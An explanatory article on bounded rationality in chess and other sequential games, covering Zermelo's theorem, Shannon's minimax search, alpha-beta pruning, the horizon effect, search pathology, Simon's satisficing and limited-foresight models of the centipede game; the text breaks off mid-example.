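# Bounded rationality in sequential games: how limits on search shape choices in chess and similar games

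## Why chess has a best move that nobody can compute

Bounded rationality is the idea that people choose as well as they can within the limits of their knowledge, reasoning and time. Sequential games, in which players move one after another, are a good place to study it. In some of these games, of which chess is the standard example, theorists can prove that a best move exists, but no human or machine can calculate it. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have built models of players who consider only part of what might happen, and tested them in laboratory games and on records of millions of chess moves.

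Chess is a game of perfect information, meaning each player always knows every move made so far, unlike in poker, where players hide their cards. Chess also involves no chance once the players have settled who takes White. A game tree can therefore show everything that can follow from a position, with a branch for each legal move, further branches for each reply, and so on until every line of play ends. One move by one player is a ply, and two plies make a full move.

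### Solving a small game from the end

Backward induction solves a game tree if the tree is small enough. It starts at the final positions and works back to the present, assuming that each player picks the best option at every point.

In an invented game of three plies, White moves, Black replies, and White moves again. Black then pays White a sum in dollars that depends on the moves they made. Each player has two options at each turn, so the game has eight possible endings.

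| White's first move | Black's reply | Sums White can then choose between | White takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | A | 4 or 1 | 4 |
| Left | B | 9 or 2 | 9 |
| Right | C | 6 or 5 | 6 |
| Right | D | 7 or 0 | 7 |

At the last ply, White takes the larger sum in each pair, as shown in the right-hand column. One ply earlier, Black wants to pay as little as possible, so Black answers Left with A, paying $4 instead of $9, and Right with C, paying $6 instead of $7. Left is therefore worth $4 to White and Right is worth $6, so White should play Right. The largest prize, $9, is out of White's reach if Black plays correctly.

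The same method works for chess, with three outcomes in place of dollar sums. A position is a win for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, a loss if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent, and a draw otherwise. A move is called winning, drawing or losing according to the result its player would get if both sides played perfectly afterward. A position can have several winning moves, and on this scale they are all equally good.

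### What Zermelo proved

The German mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the first formal treatment of such games in 1913. He asked whether one could define the value of any chess position mathematically, without appealing to an imagined perfect player. According to the theorem now named after him, in every position either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or both can force at least a draw.

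Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, translated Zermelo's paper into English and found no backward induction in it, though textbooks often credit him with inventing the method there. He defined White as winning if there is a set of continuations that all end in a White win and that includes a reply to everything Black might try. He was more interested in how long a win takes, and argued that it never needs more moves than the game has positions, because a player who reached the same position twice could have played the first time as they did the second and won sooner.

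That argument was flawed because Black need not reply the same way on both occasions, as the Hungarian mathematician Dénes König pointed out in the 1920s. Larson (2008), in *Introduction to Zermerlo's 1913 and 1927b*, also judges Zermelo's reasoning for the three-way result incomplete, though the result is right. Zermelo sent König a repaired proof about the length of wins, and László Kalmár soon proved the three-way theorem for a much wider class of games.

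Chess must be a win for White, a win for Black or a draw under perfect play, but this result doesn't show how to play. The American mathematician Claude Shannon, in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), called it "of the nature of an existence theorem" and gave the example of a variant in which players may pass. In that variant, White can get at least a draw from the starting position. If White has a winning move, White plays it. If not, White passes, and Black faces the mirror image of a position with no winning move, so Black cannot force a win either. The proof shows that White need not lose, but it doesn't identify any good move other than the pass.

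### How large the tree is

Shannon also estimated how long it would take to solve chess by brute force. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so each full move multiplies the number of possibilities by roughly 1,000. A typical game lasts about 40 full moves, which gives 10¹²⁰ lines of play. Shannon wrote that a machine checking a million lines a second would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move, though the arithmetic actually gives roughly 10¹⁰⁶ years. Hsu (2025) estimates in *Shannon's 1950 chess paper*, a set of university lecture slides, that present-day hardware is about 10⁸ times faster than Shannon's imagined computer, which would still leave roughly 10⁹⁸ years. The tree is finite because the rules end any game that goes long enough without a capture or a pawn move. The longest possible game lasts 8,848.5 full moves, according to the web page *The longest possible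 chess game*.

Storing positions takes less work than tracing lines of play, because many lines pass through the same position. Shannon considered a dictionary listing the right move for every position, estimated that it would need roughly 10⁴³ entries, and dismissed it as unfeasible. The computer scientist John Tromp got the estimate in the title of *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44* by sampling 2 million positions at random and checking whether a legal game could reach each one.

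A tablebase is a database, computed by backward induction from checkmate, that gives the exact value of every chess position it covers. A game starts with 32 pieces, but tablebases cover only positions with few. *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, by revoof, announced that Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man had completed the first free one for seven pieces, counting the two kings. *Op1*, an announcement from the free chess server Lichess, puts the number of legal positions at about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ with seven pieces and 3.8 × 10¹⁶ with eight. Lichess now offers a part of the eight-piece set that holds only 1.3% of the positions but covers about half of the eight-piece endings that people reach. In May 2026, de Man, posting as syzygy in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, wrote that he did not expect the complete eight-piece set before the end of 2030 and that it would fill 1.5 to 2 petabytes.

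### Simon's alternative

A theory that assumes players find the best move assumes something impossible, at least until most of the pieces have left the board. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the American social scientist Herbert Simon made the same objection to economic theory, which assumed that people had full knowledge of their options and unlimited skill in computation. Simon wanted to replace this "global rationality" with a kind of rational behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity people have. He saw no evidence that anyone performs the calculations the theory requires when a choice is at all complex.

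Chess was one of Simon's main examples. Every position is won, drawn or lost "in an objective sense", but a player sorts positions less precisely, into clearly won, clearly lost, won or drawn, and drawn or lost. Simon wrote that the player "needs only to look for a 'good' move" and described how White might do this at, say, move 20. White thinks of some clearly won positions, perhaps ten moves on, and picks a move that might lead to one of them. White then goes through Black's replies. If Black has an escape, White drops the move and tries another. If every reply still leads to a clearly won position, White stops looking and plays the move.

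Simon tried this kind of procedure on two middlegame positions, looking 16 plies ahead, and had to examine fewer than 100 of the roughly 10²⁴ legal lines. These two examples, worked through by the theory's own author, illustrate the idea but are not evidence of how players in general think. Simon also saw that the method depends on the game, because the search will seldom find a clearly won position unless such positions make up a decent share of those that are really won.

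He later named this way of choosing satisficing. For example, someone selling a house might decide that $15,000 is acceptable and take the first offer above that. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) describes satisficing as a combination of search and an aspiration level. The chooser discovers options, or their consequences, one at a time and stops searching when an option meets the aspiration level. With experience, this level rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. Maximising, by contrast, means evaluating all the options under consideration and taking the one that seems best.

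A player can be boundedly rational without satisficing. Someone who studies five candidate moves to a shallow depth and picks the one that looks best has limited powers but is still maximising. *Complexity and Satisficing* (Salant and Spenkuch, 2024) models this difference formally and tests the model on chess endings. Simon had already recognised one difficulty the paper had to address. Offers for a house arrive in a fixed order, but nobody knows the order in which a chess player considers moves. If two moves both force checkmate, a satisficer plays whichever comes to mind first, and the theory cannot predict which that will be.

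Simon argued that players can't reliably decide when to stop searching by asking whether another minute of thought is worth the effort, as an economist might suggest. He had written down a version of the economist's argument himself, but he thought it required players to estimate the effort and benefit of further search in a situation already too complicated to work out. He did allow that, in the long run, shifting aspiration levels might lead people to much the same choices.

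### Limits and lapses

In *Satisficing*, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) trace two traditions that use the term "bounded rationality" differently. Simon studied people in situations where the conditions assumed by standard theory do not hold, as in chess, where the problem is well defined but nobody can compute the best move. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky assumed those conditions held and treated departures from the theory as flaws in people's thinking. Simon insisted that "bounded rationality is not irrationality."

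When a chess player departs from the best move, researchers can try to use data to tell whether the cause was a computational constraint or an error of judgement. A computational constraint limits how much of the game tree a player can examine or how accurately the player can evaluate positions. An error of judgement is a worse choice than the player's own capacity to search would support, such as a careless move made because the player is ahead.

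Researchers studying this question need to measure both the player and the move. For the player, they use the Elo rating, which estimates playing strength from past results. A player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to score about 64% of the available game points, with a draw counting as half a point.

When few pieces remain, people can look up the best move in a tablebase. Otherwise they use an engine, a program that picks chess moves. Engines have usually combined two parts, one that searches ahead through the tree of possible moves and one that gives each position the search reaches a numerical score (Plaat, 2026, *Learning to Play*). Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked this way.

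Engine scores are measured in pawns, where 1 is roughly the advantage of one extra pawn and a centipawn is a hundredth of that. The scale comes from the old rule of thumb that a queen is worth about nine pawns, a rook five, and a bishop or knight three. Shannon built a crude scoring formula on it, subtracting half a pawn for certain weak pawns and adding a tenth for each extra legal move. An engine's score varies continuously, whereas a tablebase classifies positions only as wins, draws or losses. Shannon observed that with perfect play, the smallest winning advantage is as good as checkmate on the next move.

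Even if we know exactly how good a move is, we may not know why the player chose it. Suppose White has a king on e1 and a pawn on e2, the square in front of it. Black has only a king, on e8, at the far end of the same column, and it is White's turn. If the pawn reaches the far end, it becomes a queen and White wins easily, so Black must get the king in its way. White has six legal moves. Moving the king forward to d2 or f2 wins, because the king can then get far enough ahead of the pawn to clear a path. The other four moves draw, including the tempting two-square pawn push.

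Two players each turn a won ending into a draw by pushing the pawn when they should move the king first. The first is a beginner who has never seen this kind of ending and looks three plies ahead, where the pawn is closer to its goal and the position seems fine. The pawn needs about a dozen full moves to become a queen, so proving the win by calculation alone means looking more than 20 plies ahead. The second is an experienced player who knows that the king should go first and would remember it after five seconds' thought, but moves at once because the game looks won. The beginner runs into a computational constraint, while the expert makes an error of judgement. The tablebase records the same result for both moves.

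A correct move is no easier to interpret. Two of the six moves win, so a player choosing at random would find one of them a third of the time. To tell the beginner from the expert, a researcher needs more information than the move itself, such as how long each of them thought or how well each does in other equally hard positions.

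## Choosing a move by searching a few moves ahead

A player who cannot search to the end of the game tree can still examine the first few plies and estimate the value of the positions reached. Shannon turned this idea into a procedure in his 1950 paper, which also showed that searching the whole tree is infeasible. Most later models of limited search build on his procedure.

Shannon started with games that don't require looking far ahead. In Nim, two players take turns removing one or more matches from a single heap, and whoever takes the last match wins. A player can judge a position by writing the heap sizes in binary, one under another, and counting the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player to move loses against correct play. Otherwise that player can win. With heaps of 1, 2 and 4, the winning move is to take one match from the largest heap, because heaps of 1, 2 and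 3 give an even count in both columns. A player who knows this rule only has to check the position after each possible move, so the search never goes beyond one ply.

Nobody has found such a rule for chess. Players have rules of thumb about material, mobility, weak pawns and exposed kings, and Shannon's scoring formula combined some of these into a single number. A formula like this is a static evaluation, an estimate of how good a position is without searching ahead. It is often wrong, so Shannon applied it to positions a few moves ahead rather than to the current one.

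### The procedure

The player expands the tree to a fixed depth of d plies, applies the static evaluation to every position at that depth, carries the values back to the present, and plays the best first move. The horizon is the furthest point that the player examines, here d plies away. Let V(p, d) be the value to White of position p after a search of d plies, and e(p) its static evaluation. Then:

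- V(p, d) = the actual result, if the game has ended at p.
- V(p, 0) = e(p), if the game has not ended.
- V(p, d) = the largest V(q, d − 1) among the positions q that can follow, if White is to move.
- V(p, d) = the smallest V(q, d − 1) among the positions q that can follow, if Black is to move.

Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau (2018) state the rule in much the same way in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search*. It is called minimax because it alternates between taking the minimum and the maximum value. Shannon illustrated it with a two-ply search in which White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies leave White at +1 after the first move, −7 after the second and −6 after the third, so White chooses the first.

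Apart from the second line, this is backward induction. If d is large enough to reach the end of every line of play, the search never uses the static evaluation and its answer is exact. For example, a three-ply search solves the three-ply dollar game in the previous section. The model therefore represents a player's limits by the depth d and the quality of e. It also assumes that Black will choose the reply that White's evaluation rates worst for White, although a real opponent may see more or less than White does.

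### What a search costs

*A Review of Game-Tree Pruning* (Marsland, 1986) gives the average number of legal moves in a chess position as about 35, slightly more than Shannon's 30. At that average, a search of four plies (two moves by each player) ends in 35⁴, or about 1.5 million, positions. Shannon calculated that a machine evaluating a million positions a second would need more than 16 minutes per move to look three full moves ahead.

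Much of this work is unnecessary. In Shannon's example, suppose White has already found that the first move is worth +1. White then examines the second move and finds that one of Black's three replies leads to −7. White can skip the other two replies, because Black would choose one of them only if it were at least as bad for White. The second move is therefore worth at most −7, which is less than the +1 White can get from the first.

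Alpha-beta pruning applies this reasoning throughout the tree. The algorithm tracks alpha, the value White can already guarantee elsewhere, and beta, the value Black can already guarantee elsewhere. It abandons a branch as soon as one of the players is sure to avoid it. It drops only branches that cannot affect the result, so it returns the same value as the full search.

How much it saves depends on the order in which it examines the moves. If the best move comes first in every position, the number of end positions falls to the minimum that the computer scientists Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore derived, which Marsland gives for W legal moves and a depth of D plies:

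W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1

The brackets round half the depth up in one exponent and down in the other. For W = 35 and D = 4, the formula gives 35² + 35² − 1 = 2,449.

Plaat explains why the exponent is halved. A proof that a position is worth at least some value to White needs only one good move at each White turn, but it must cover every Black reply. A proof that the position is worth no more than that value needs only one good Black reply to every White move. So each proof branches 35 ways only on every other ply. The formula subtracts 1 because the two proofs share a single line of play.

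| Depth in plies | End positions without pruning | End positions with ideal ordering |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 69 |
| 4 | 1,500,625 | 2,449 |
| 6 | 1,838,265,625 | 85,749 |
| 8 | 2,251,875,390,625 | 3,001,249 |

Alpha-beta pruning saves nothing if the best moves are examined last. According to Plaat, strong programs examine the best move first in more than 90% of positions, largely by running quick shallow searches and using the results to order the moves for deeper ones. By evaluating about 1.5 million end positions, a program can search four plies without pruning and about seven with ideal ordering. A player with a good sense of which moves to try first can thus see much further ahead with the same effort, even without being better at judging the final positions.

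People examine far fewer positions than a full search does. Shannon reports an experiment in which the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess masters to think aloud while choosing a move. One master considered 16 lines, between one and nine plies long, and 44 positions in all. A full search of two plies would have ended in over a thousand positions. Shannon called the full fixed-depth search "type A" and proposed a "type B" that would follow forceful moves further and ignore most of the others.

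Selecting moves in this way differs from alpha-beta pruning because the player discards moves that look bad without proving that they are. Marsland calls the practice "error prone and dangerous" in programs. Shannon warned against screening out moves that leave a piece open to capture, since these are often strong when the opponent cannot safely take it. A human player may therefore miss a refutation only two plies away because they never considered the move. People also search some lines more deeply than others, whereas the simple model searches every line to the same depth.

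### A pawn now, a queen later

Suppose White and Black have equal material, and White's static evaluation counts only pieces, with a pawn worth 1 and a queen worth 9. White is choosing between two moves.

In Move A, White's queen captures an undefended pawn. Black answers with a quiet move that attacks the queen and covers all its escape squares. White's next move can't save the queen or win anything in return, and Black takes it on the fourth ply. Move B is a quiet developing move, after which neither side can win material in the next few plies.

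| Plies searched | Value of A | Value of B | White plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 0 | A |
| 2 | +1 | 0 | A |
| 3 | +1 | 0 | A |
| 4 | −8 | 0 | B |

Searching three plies instead of one does not help White, because the loss is still one ply beyond the end of the search. Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, called this type of error the horizon effect and attributed it to how the static evaluation interacts with the rule for ending the search.

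The effect can also make a bad position worse. Suppose White has played A, Black has trapped the queen, and White searches two plies. Every ordinary move scores −8 because Black takes the queen on the second ply. But White also has a pawn move that gives check, and Black's only legal reply is to capture the pawn. After those two plies, White has lost a pawn but still has the queen, so the move scores 0. White plays it, but the queen is still trapped on the next turn, and the final loss is 9 instead of 8.

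Marsland uses the term mainly for delaying moves like this one. In his example, a White bishop attacks a Black queen that cannot be saved, and Black can push four pawns into the bishop's path one after another. An eight-ply search ends after the bishop has captured all four pawns but before it takes the queen, so the queen appears safe.

Programmers reduce the problem by not evaluating positions in the middle of an exchange of captures. Shannon pointed out that if White captures a queen and Black is about to recapture, a search that stops between the two moves will credit White with an extra queen. He proposed continuing each line until the position was quiet. The usual version, called quiescence search, continues past the normal depth but considers only captures and sometimes a few other forcing moves.

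In the example, following captures reduces the search depth needed to find the loss by exactly one ply. After three plies Black can take the queen, so a three-ply search that then follows captures finds the loss and chooses B. A two-ply search still chooses A, because it stops with White to move, and White has nothing to capture. Black's decisive move was quiet, and a search that extends only captures will not examine it. Marsland wrote in 1986 that no theory determined which moves such a search should include, and that all chess programs showed the horizon effect to some degree.

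### What the model predicts

A player's mistakes should cluster where the refutation lies beyond their search depth, rather than occur at random. In the example, White picks A because it looks best after one, two or three plies. Researchers can look for this pattern by using an engine to score human mistakes at each depth.

*Depth of Satisficing* (Regan, 2015) describes a case from the 2008 world championship match. Vladimir Kramnik captured a pawn with his knight against Viswanathan Anand, expecting to come out a pawn ahead. The engine Stockfish also rated the capture favorably at depths 9 to 14. At depth 15 its score for the capture dropped sharply, because Anand had a knight move, on the twelfth ply of the line, that let a pawn through to become a queen. Kramnik resigned soon after Anand played the knight move.

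Regan and Tamal Biswas looked for the same pattern in about 1.08 million analysed moves from over 17,500 tournament games played from 2010 to 2014. They took positions where the engine's evaluation of the human move fell as it searched deeper, and found the depth at which the engine's best move overtook the human's on average. This crossover depth rose steadily with Elo rating, from near zero for novices to just above 10 for the best players. The results were similar with Stockfish and a second engine, Komodo.

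Some crossing is expected, since Regan and Biswas selected moves that looked worse with more search. Their selection does not explain why the crossover comes later for stronger players, which the model predicts. The crossover depths don't measure how many plies people look ahead, because engines extend some lines and cut others short. Regan calls the crossover the "depth of satisficing", but it doesn't show that players stop at the first acceptable move, because a maximiser with a fixed horizon would produce the same curve.

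**Payoffs beyond the horizon should affect a player's choice only through the static evaluation.** In the chess example, a three-ply player would choose A whether it led to losing a queen or the whole game on the fourth ply. In the dollar game, the static evaluation does let later payoffs affect the choice. The possible final sums are $4, $1, $9 and $2 if White plays Left, and $6, $5, $7 and $0 if White plays Right. If White looks one ply ahead and values each position at the average of the sums still possible, Left is worth $4 and Right $4.50, so White plays Right, which happens to be correct.

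If the 9 is raised to 13, Left is worth $5 by this evaluation, and White switches to it. A perfect player would ignore the change, because Black would never let White collect the 13. A distant payoff can thus affect a short-sighted player's choice when it should not, and a player whose evaluation ignores distant payoffs will miss the ones that should matter. Experimenters can vary payoffs this way in short games where they know the right answer.

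**A player who searches d plies ahead should play correctly once every line ends within d plies**, because nothing is left to estimate. Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020) note in *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* that chess engines, too, can determine the optimal move only in endings with very few pieces and in positions where they can see a forced checkmate or a forced draw by repetition. Play need not improve gradually before then, because in some games an estimate made two plies before the end is still almost useless.

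A better evaluation can substitute for depth. If White's evaluation counted an attacked queen with no safe square as already lost, a two-ply search would be enough for White to reject A. A player who had learned that queens get trapped when they take that pawn could reject the capture after one ply. Nim is the extreme case because its evaluation is perfect, so one ply always suffices.

ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* retells an example from Berliner's doctoral thesis in which any human player can see at once that Black's pawns will capture White's bishop on a4. Early programs that looked only about three plies ahead could go wrong in this position. The human does not necessarily calculate further than the program, and may simply know that bishops surrounded by pawns tend to be captured.

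This makes it hard to infer from a move how far ahead a player looks. Someone who avoids the pawn may have searched four plies or remembered a similar trap. Shannon observed that a designer can adjust a program's strength by changing its search depth or by adding or removing terms in its evaluation. Anyone who fits a search model to human moves has to estimate both the depth and the evaluation.

The model also predicts that a player will make no mistakes within its search horizon. Shannon wrote that a machine of this type would play "brilliantly" within that horizon, readily giving up its queen if it could complete a winning combination in time. It would never overlook something two plies away through laziness, overconfidence in a won position or defeatism in a lost one, all of which Shannon listed as human failings. If a player who regularly finds four-ply refutations falls for a two-ply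 trap, the depth limit alone does not explain it. The player may never have considered the refuting move, or may have made an error of judgement.

### When looking further makes play worse

Deeper search need not lead to better choices, although the discussion so far has relied on that assumption. Dana Nau, an American computer scientist, and Don Beal discovered this independently around 1980. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Pathology*, Beal built a simple mathematical model of minimax and was surprised to find that the values it carried back were slightly less reliable than the evaluations they came from.

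In *Pathology on Game Trees*, Nau (1980) studied artificial game trees in which every position has m + n moves and, wherever the choice matters, m of them are correct and n are wrong. The static evaluation gives each position a whole-number score, with errors that are independent from one position to the next. Nau proved that, as the search gets deeper without reaching the end of the game, the probability of choosing a correct move approaches m/(m + n), the same as for a random choice. This holds for almost every pattern of errors and all but finitely many values of m and n. The deeper the search, the more likely it is that all the moves receive the same value, leaving the player to guess.

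Zuckerman and colleagues use a simple calculation to show how errors can grow. In their example, every position is a win or a loss and has two moves, and the static evaluation is wrong 10% of the time. White can evaluate the current position directly or look one ply ahead and take the better of the two results.

- If both moves win, looking ahead gives the wrong verdict only when both evaluations are wrong, which happens 1% of the time.
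- If one move wins and the other loses, the verdict is wrong 9% of the time.
- If both moves lose, one mistaken evaluation is enough to make the position look won, and the verdict is wrong 19% of the time.

Taking the maximum favours evaluations that are too high, so looking ahead makes White do worse when every move loses. Zuckerman and colleagues conclude that any game both players can win must contain stretches where deeper search increases the error. They call these stretches local pathologies. Whether deeper search increases the error over the whole game depends on how common they are.

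Nau (1982) compared two artificial games in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* to find out why chess seemed to escape pathology. The computer scientist Judea Pearl had invented the first game to study search methods. It starts with a board on which each square has a random value of 1 or 0. The first player cuts the board in half vertically and discards one half, the second does the same horizontally, and they alternate until one square remains. The player who moved last wins if that square holds a 1 and loses if it holds a 0. The natural way to evaluate a position is to count the 1s left on the board.

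The second game has the same moves and evaluation as the first, but its board is set up differently. Nau gave every branch of the tree a random value of +1 or −1 and defined a position's strength as the sum of the values on the path leading to it. A final square holds a 1 if its strength is positive. Each move changes the strength by 1, so positions close together in the tree tend to have similar strengths.

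The table shows how often a player chose correctly 14 plies from the end, in positions where only one of the two moves was right. Nau calculated the figures for Pearl's game exactly and estimated those for the gradual game by simulating 3,200 boards.

| Plies searched | Pearl's game | Gradual game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 88% |
| 4 | 58% | 92% |
| 8 | 56% | 96% |
| 12 | 50% | 98% |
| 13 | 100% | 100% |

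In Pearl's game, a player who searches 12 plies does no better than one who tosses a coin, but a player who searches 13 plies never errs. Nau also tested a common explanation for why deeper search doesn't make play worse in chess, which is that evaluations become more accurate as the end approaches. Evaluations in Pearl's game also become much more accurate near the end, yet deeper search still makes play worse.

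The main difference between the games is whether neighbouring positions resemble each other. The two halves of a board in Pearl's game are unrelated, so a good position may be next to a hopeless one. A chess move usually changes little, so a strong position tends to lead to other strong positions. Nau suggested this similarity as a likely reason why pathology does not appear in chess and checkers, but did not prove it. Later work supports his explanation. Zuckerman and colleagues report that researchers who removed this similarity from their trees, by various methods, all produced pathology. Having many moves to choose from also makes pathology more likely, as does an evaluation with few possible values.

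The problem also occurs in some real games. Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, found it in two chess endgames and in kalah, an African board game that they modified for the experiments. Zuckerman and colleagues report that 5.5% to 9.2% of positions in the chess endgames were pathological, although deeper search was still better overall. Kalah was pathological throughout the game when players had enough moves to choose from.

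Deeper search can make evaluations less accurate and still lead to better moves. Aleksander Sadikov's team found this in the ending of king and rook against king, in an experiment that Zuckerman and colleagues describe. The errors were similar for all the moves, so they did not change the ranking, which is all that matters for choosing a move.

Kramnik's capture shows that searching deeper does not always improve a player's choice in a given position. Stockfish scored the move as bad for White at depths below 9, good from 9 to 14, and bad again from 15. A player who looked less far ahead than Kramnik might not have taken the pawn.

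## What happens when both players see only part of the game

Minimax assumes that the opponent has the same evaluation and the same horizon, but real opponents may not. In the trapped queen example, White loses the queen only if Black finds the quiet move that attacks it. Black must look three plies ahead to see the point of that move, through the attack, White's reply and the capture of the queen. If Black searches only two plies, the attack looks no better than any other quiet move and White may well get away with taking the pawn, so whether taking it is a mistake depends on how far ahead Black can see.

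In *Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Learning* (2003), a review of game theory and game-playing programs, the economist Philippe Jehiel argued that each player's evaluation is a private approximation of the truth, so there is no reason for two players' evaluations to match or for their search depths to be equal. He still saw some merit in minimax for chess, where one player's gain is the other's loss. If White's evaluation is nearly accurate, a move that is good against the best reply is safe against any reply, and the only drawback is that White may miss a chance to exploit a weak opponent. This argument fails in games where both players can gain or lose together, because an opponent pursuing their own payoff has no reason to minimise the other player's.

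To model two short-sighted players, economists must specify how far each one sees, what value stands in for the part they cannot see, what each believes about the other, and whether those beliefs must be correct. They have made quite different choices, which can completely change the predicted play.

### A six-move centipede game

In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a pot of money, which ends the game, or pass, which makes the pot grow. Robert Rosenthal introduced the game in 1981. In the version Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey used in a 1992 experiment, the pot starts at 50 cents and doubles with every pass, and whoever takes gets 80% of it.

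| Move | Who decides | Anna gets if the game ends here | Ben gets if the game ends here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anna | $0.40 | $0.10 |
| 2 | Ben | $0.20 | $0.80 |
| 3 | Anna | $1.60 | $0.40 |
| 4 | Ben | $0.80 | $3.20 |
| 5 | Anna | $6.40 | $1.60 |
| 6 | Ben | $3.20 | $12.80 |
| Ben passes at move 6 | | $25.60 | $6.40 |

At move 6 Ben prefers $12.80 to $6.40, so he takes. Anna expects this, so at move 5 she takes $6.40 rather than pass and get $3.20. Ben expects that, so he takes at move 4, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier move. Backward induction predicts that Anna takes 40 cents at move 1, although both players would do far better if they passed a few times.

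Now suppose that each player sees two plies ahead, meaning their own move and the other player's reply. Mantovani (2012) modelled this kind of player in a doctoral thesis, *Essays in Forward Looking Behavior in Strategic Interactions*, and called the approach limited backward induction. The player cuts the game off at the horizon, assigns each position there a stand-in payoff for each player, and solves the shortened game by backward induction. The stand-in could be, among other options, the average of all the payoffs that could still follow or the smallest of them.

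When the average payoff is the stand-in, Anna reasons at move 1 that if she and Ben both pass, five endings remain possible, which pay her $7.52 and Ben $4.88 on average. Ben would rather have $4.88 than the 80 cents he could take at move 2, so she expects him to pass. Passing is therefore worth $7.52 to her and taking is worth 40 cents, so she passes. When the smallest payoff is the stand-in, the same two passes are worth 80 cents to Anna and 40 cents to Ben. She now expects Ben to take his 80 cents, which would leave her with 20 cents, so she takes at once. The next table gives the same calculation for every move.

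| Move | Who decides | Value of taking | Value of passing, average as stand-in | Value of passing, smallest payoff as stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anna | $0.40 | $7.52 | $0.20 |
| 2 | Ben | $0.80 | $6.00 | $0.40 |
| 3 | Anna | $1.60 | $11.73 | $0.80 |
| 4 | Ben | $3.20 | $9.60 | $1.60 |
| 5 | Anna | $6.40 | $3.20 | $3.20 |
| 6 | Ben | $12.80 | $6.40 | $6.40 |

Both pairs of players see equally far ahead, but they use different stand-ins for the part of the game they can't see. Players who use the average payoff pass four times, and Anna takes $6.40 at move 5, when she can first see the end of the game. Players who use the smallest payoff stop at move 1, as perfect reasoners would.

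Mantovani wrote that any stand-in meeting a few basic conditions will make passing look better than taking at the edge of a player's foresight. One condition is that a position must be worth at least as much as another if its worst payoff is no lower than the other's best. But the smallest payoff, which he noted meets all of his conditions, makes taking look better in this game. The prediction that short-sighted players will pass therefore also requires assuming that they are at least moderately hopeful about what they cannot see.

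### Wrong beliefs about the other player

At move 4, Ben passes because he expects Anna to pass too, which he values at $9.60. She takes instead, and he gets $1.60 when he could have had $3.20. He makes this mistake because players in the model assume that the next player sees one ply less than they do. A player who sees three plies ahead, for example, solves the shortened game as though the next player saw only two. Players make the same assumption about their own later moves, so they also underestimate how far ahead they will see later.

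The model does not require these beliefs to be correct. Mantovani offers it as an account of how people play a game they have not practised. Each player makes the best choice within their own shortened game, and there is no equilibrium between the two players. Foresight increases with the stakes, decreases with the number of possible endings, and depends on how much effort thinking takes each person.

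The model applies to other games in which players cannot see ahead to the end. Suppose two people bargain over $5 for up to three rounds, taking turns to make an offer, and the sum halves each time they fail to agree. Anna makes the offer in the third round, when only $1.25 remains, and she can keep nearly all of it. Ben must therefore offer her about $1.25 of the $2.50 in round 2, which leaves him the same amount, so Anna needs to offer him only about $1.25 in round 1. If Anna sees no further than round 2, she might assume that they would split the last $1.25 equally. She then thinks that Ben could offer her 63 cents in round 2 and keep $1.87, so she offers him $1.87 in round 1. She offers more because she overlooks the advantage of making the last offer. Mantovani points out that people in one experiment offered robots $1.84 on average.

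### Which stand-ins make sense

Since the choice of stand-in matters so much, one would like to derive it from something more basic. Ke (2019), in *Boundedly rational backward induction*, did this for a person who faces a series of choices alone. The person looks κ stages ahead perfectly. Beyond that, a set of n options with values U₁ to Uₙ is worth

f⁻¹((f(U₁) + … + f(Uₙ)) / n)

where f is an increasing function. The person transforms each value by f, averages the results and transforms back. If f is a straight line, this is the ordinary average. If f is the square root, two unseen options worth $1 and $9 are together worth $4 instead of $5, because the average of 1 and 3 is 2, and 2 squared is 4. The more sharply f flattens out, the closer the result comes to the smallest value, and a sufficiently steepening f brings it close to the largest. Ke's formula therefore covers the whole range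 from pessimism to optimism, with both of the stand-ins in the centipede example as special or limiting cases.

Ke proved that the formula follows from conditions on how a person ranks decision trees. For example, improving one unseen option must make the whole set better, and merging a good set of unseen options with a bad one must produce something in between. Another condition applies when a better outcome in a crowded branch trades places with a worse one in a branch with fewer options. The person must like the new tree at least as much, because the better outcome now stands out more. Someone who likes neatly organised trees, with all the bags in one branch and all the jackets in another, could violate this condition.

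The proof also shows that a person's rankings determine κ and f uniquely (f up to a change of scale). In principle, an experimenter could therefore measure a person's stand-in by asking them to choose between trees, instead of guessing it.

When the unseen part has several stages, the decision maker in Ke's model averages stage by stage, so near endings count for more than distant ones. With a straight-line f, averaging this way over the unseen part of the centipede game, from move 3 onward, gives the five endings weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/16. Anna's stand-in for the unseen part falls from $7.52 to $3.60, but she would still pass.

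Ke deliberately limited his theory to decisions made by one person. Someone who passes in a centipede game may have reasoned perfectly and expect the other player to make a mistake, or may care about fairness, so passing reveals little about foresight. His theory therefore doesn't cover beliefs about an opponent, but it does allow people to mispredict their own choices. In his example, a person with κ = 1 chooses between a sure 1.8, a branch containing 0 and 1, and a branch that offers either 2 or a further choice among 0, 1.5 and 3. The person can't yet see the options in the further choice and values it at the average of those options, 1.5, so they enter that branch planning to take the 2. One step later, they see the 3 and change their plan.

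### Forecasts that have to be right

Jehiel thought that people who repeatedly played the same game would not keep making plans they never followed. His 2003 review gives an example with up to three steps. Going down at the first step pays $1 and ends the game, while going up pays nothing and leads to a second step. Going up at the second step pays $2, followed by a loss of 50 cents or $1. Going down there pays nothing, followed by a choice between gaining $2 and losing $1.

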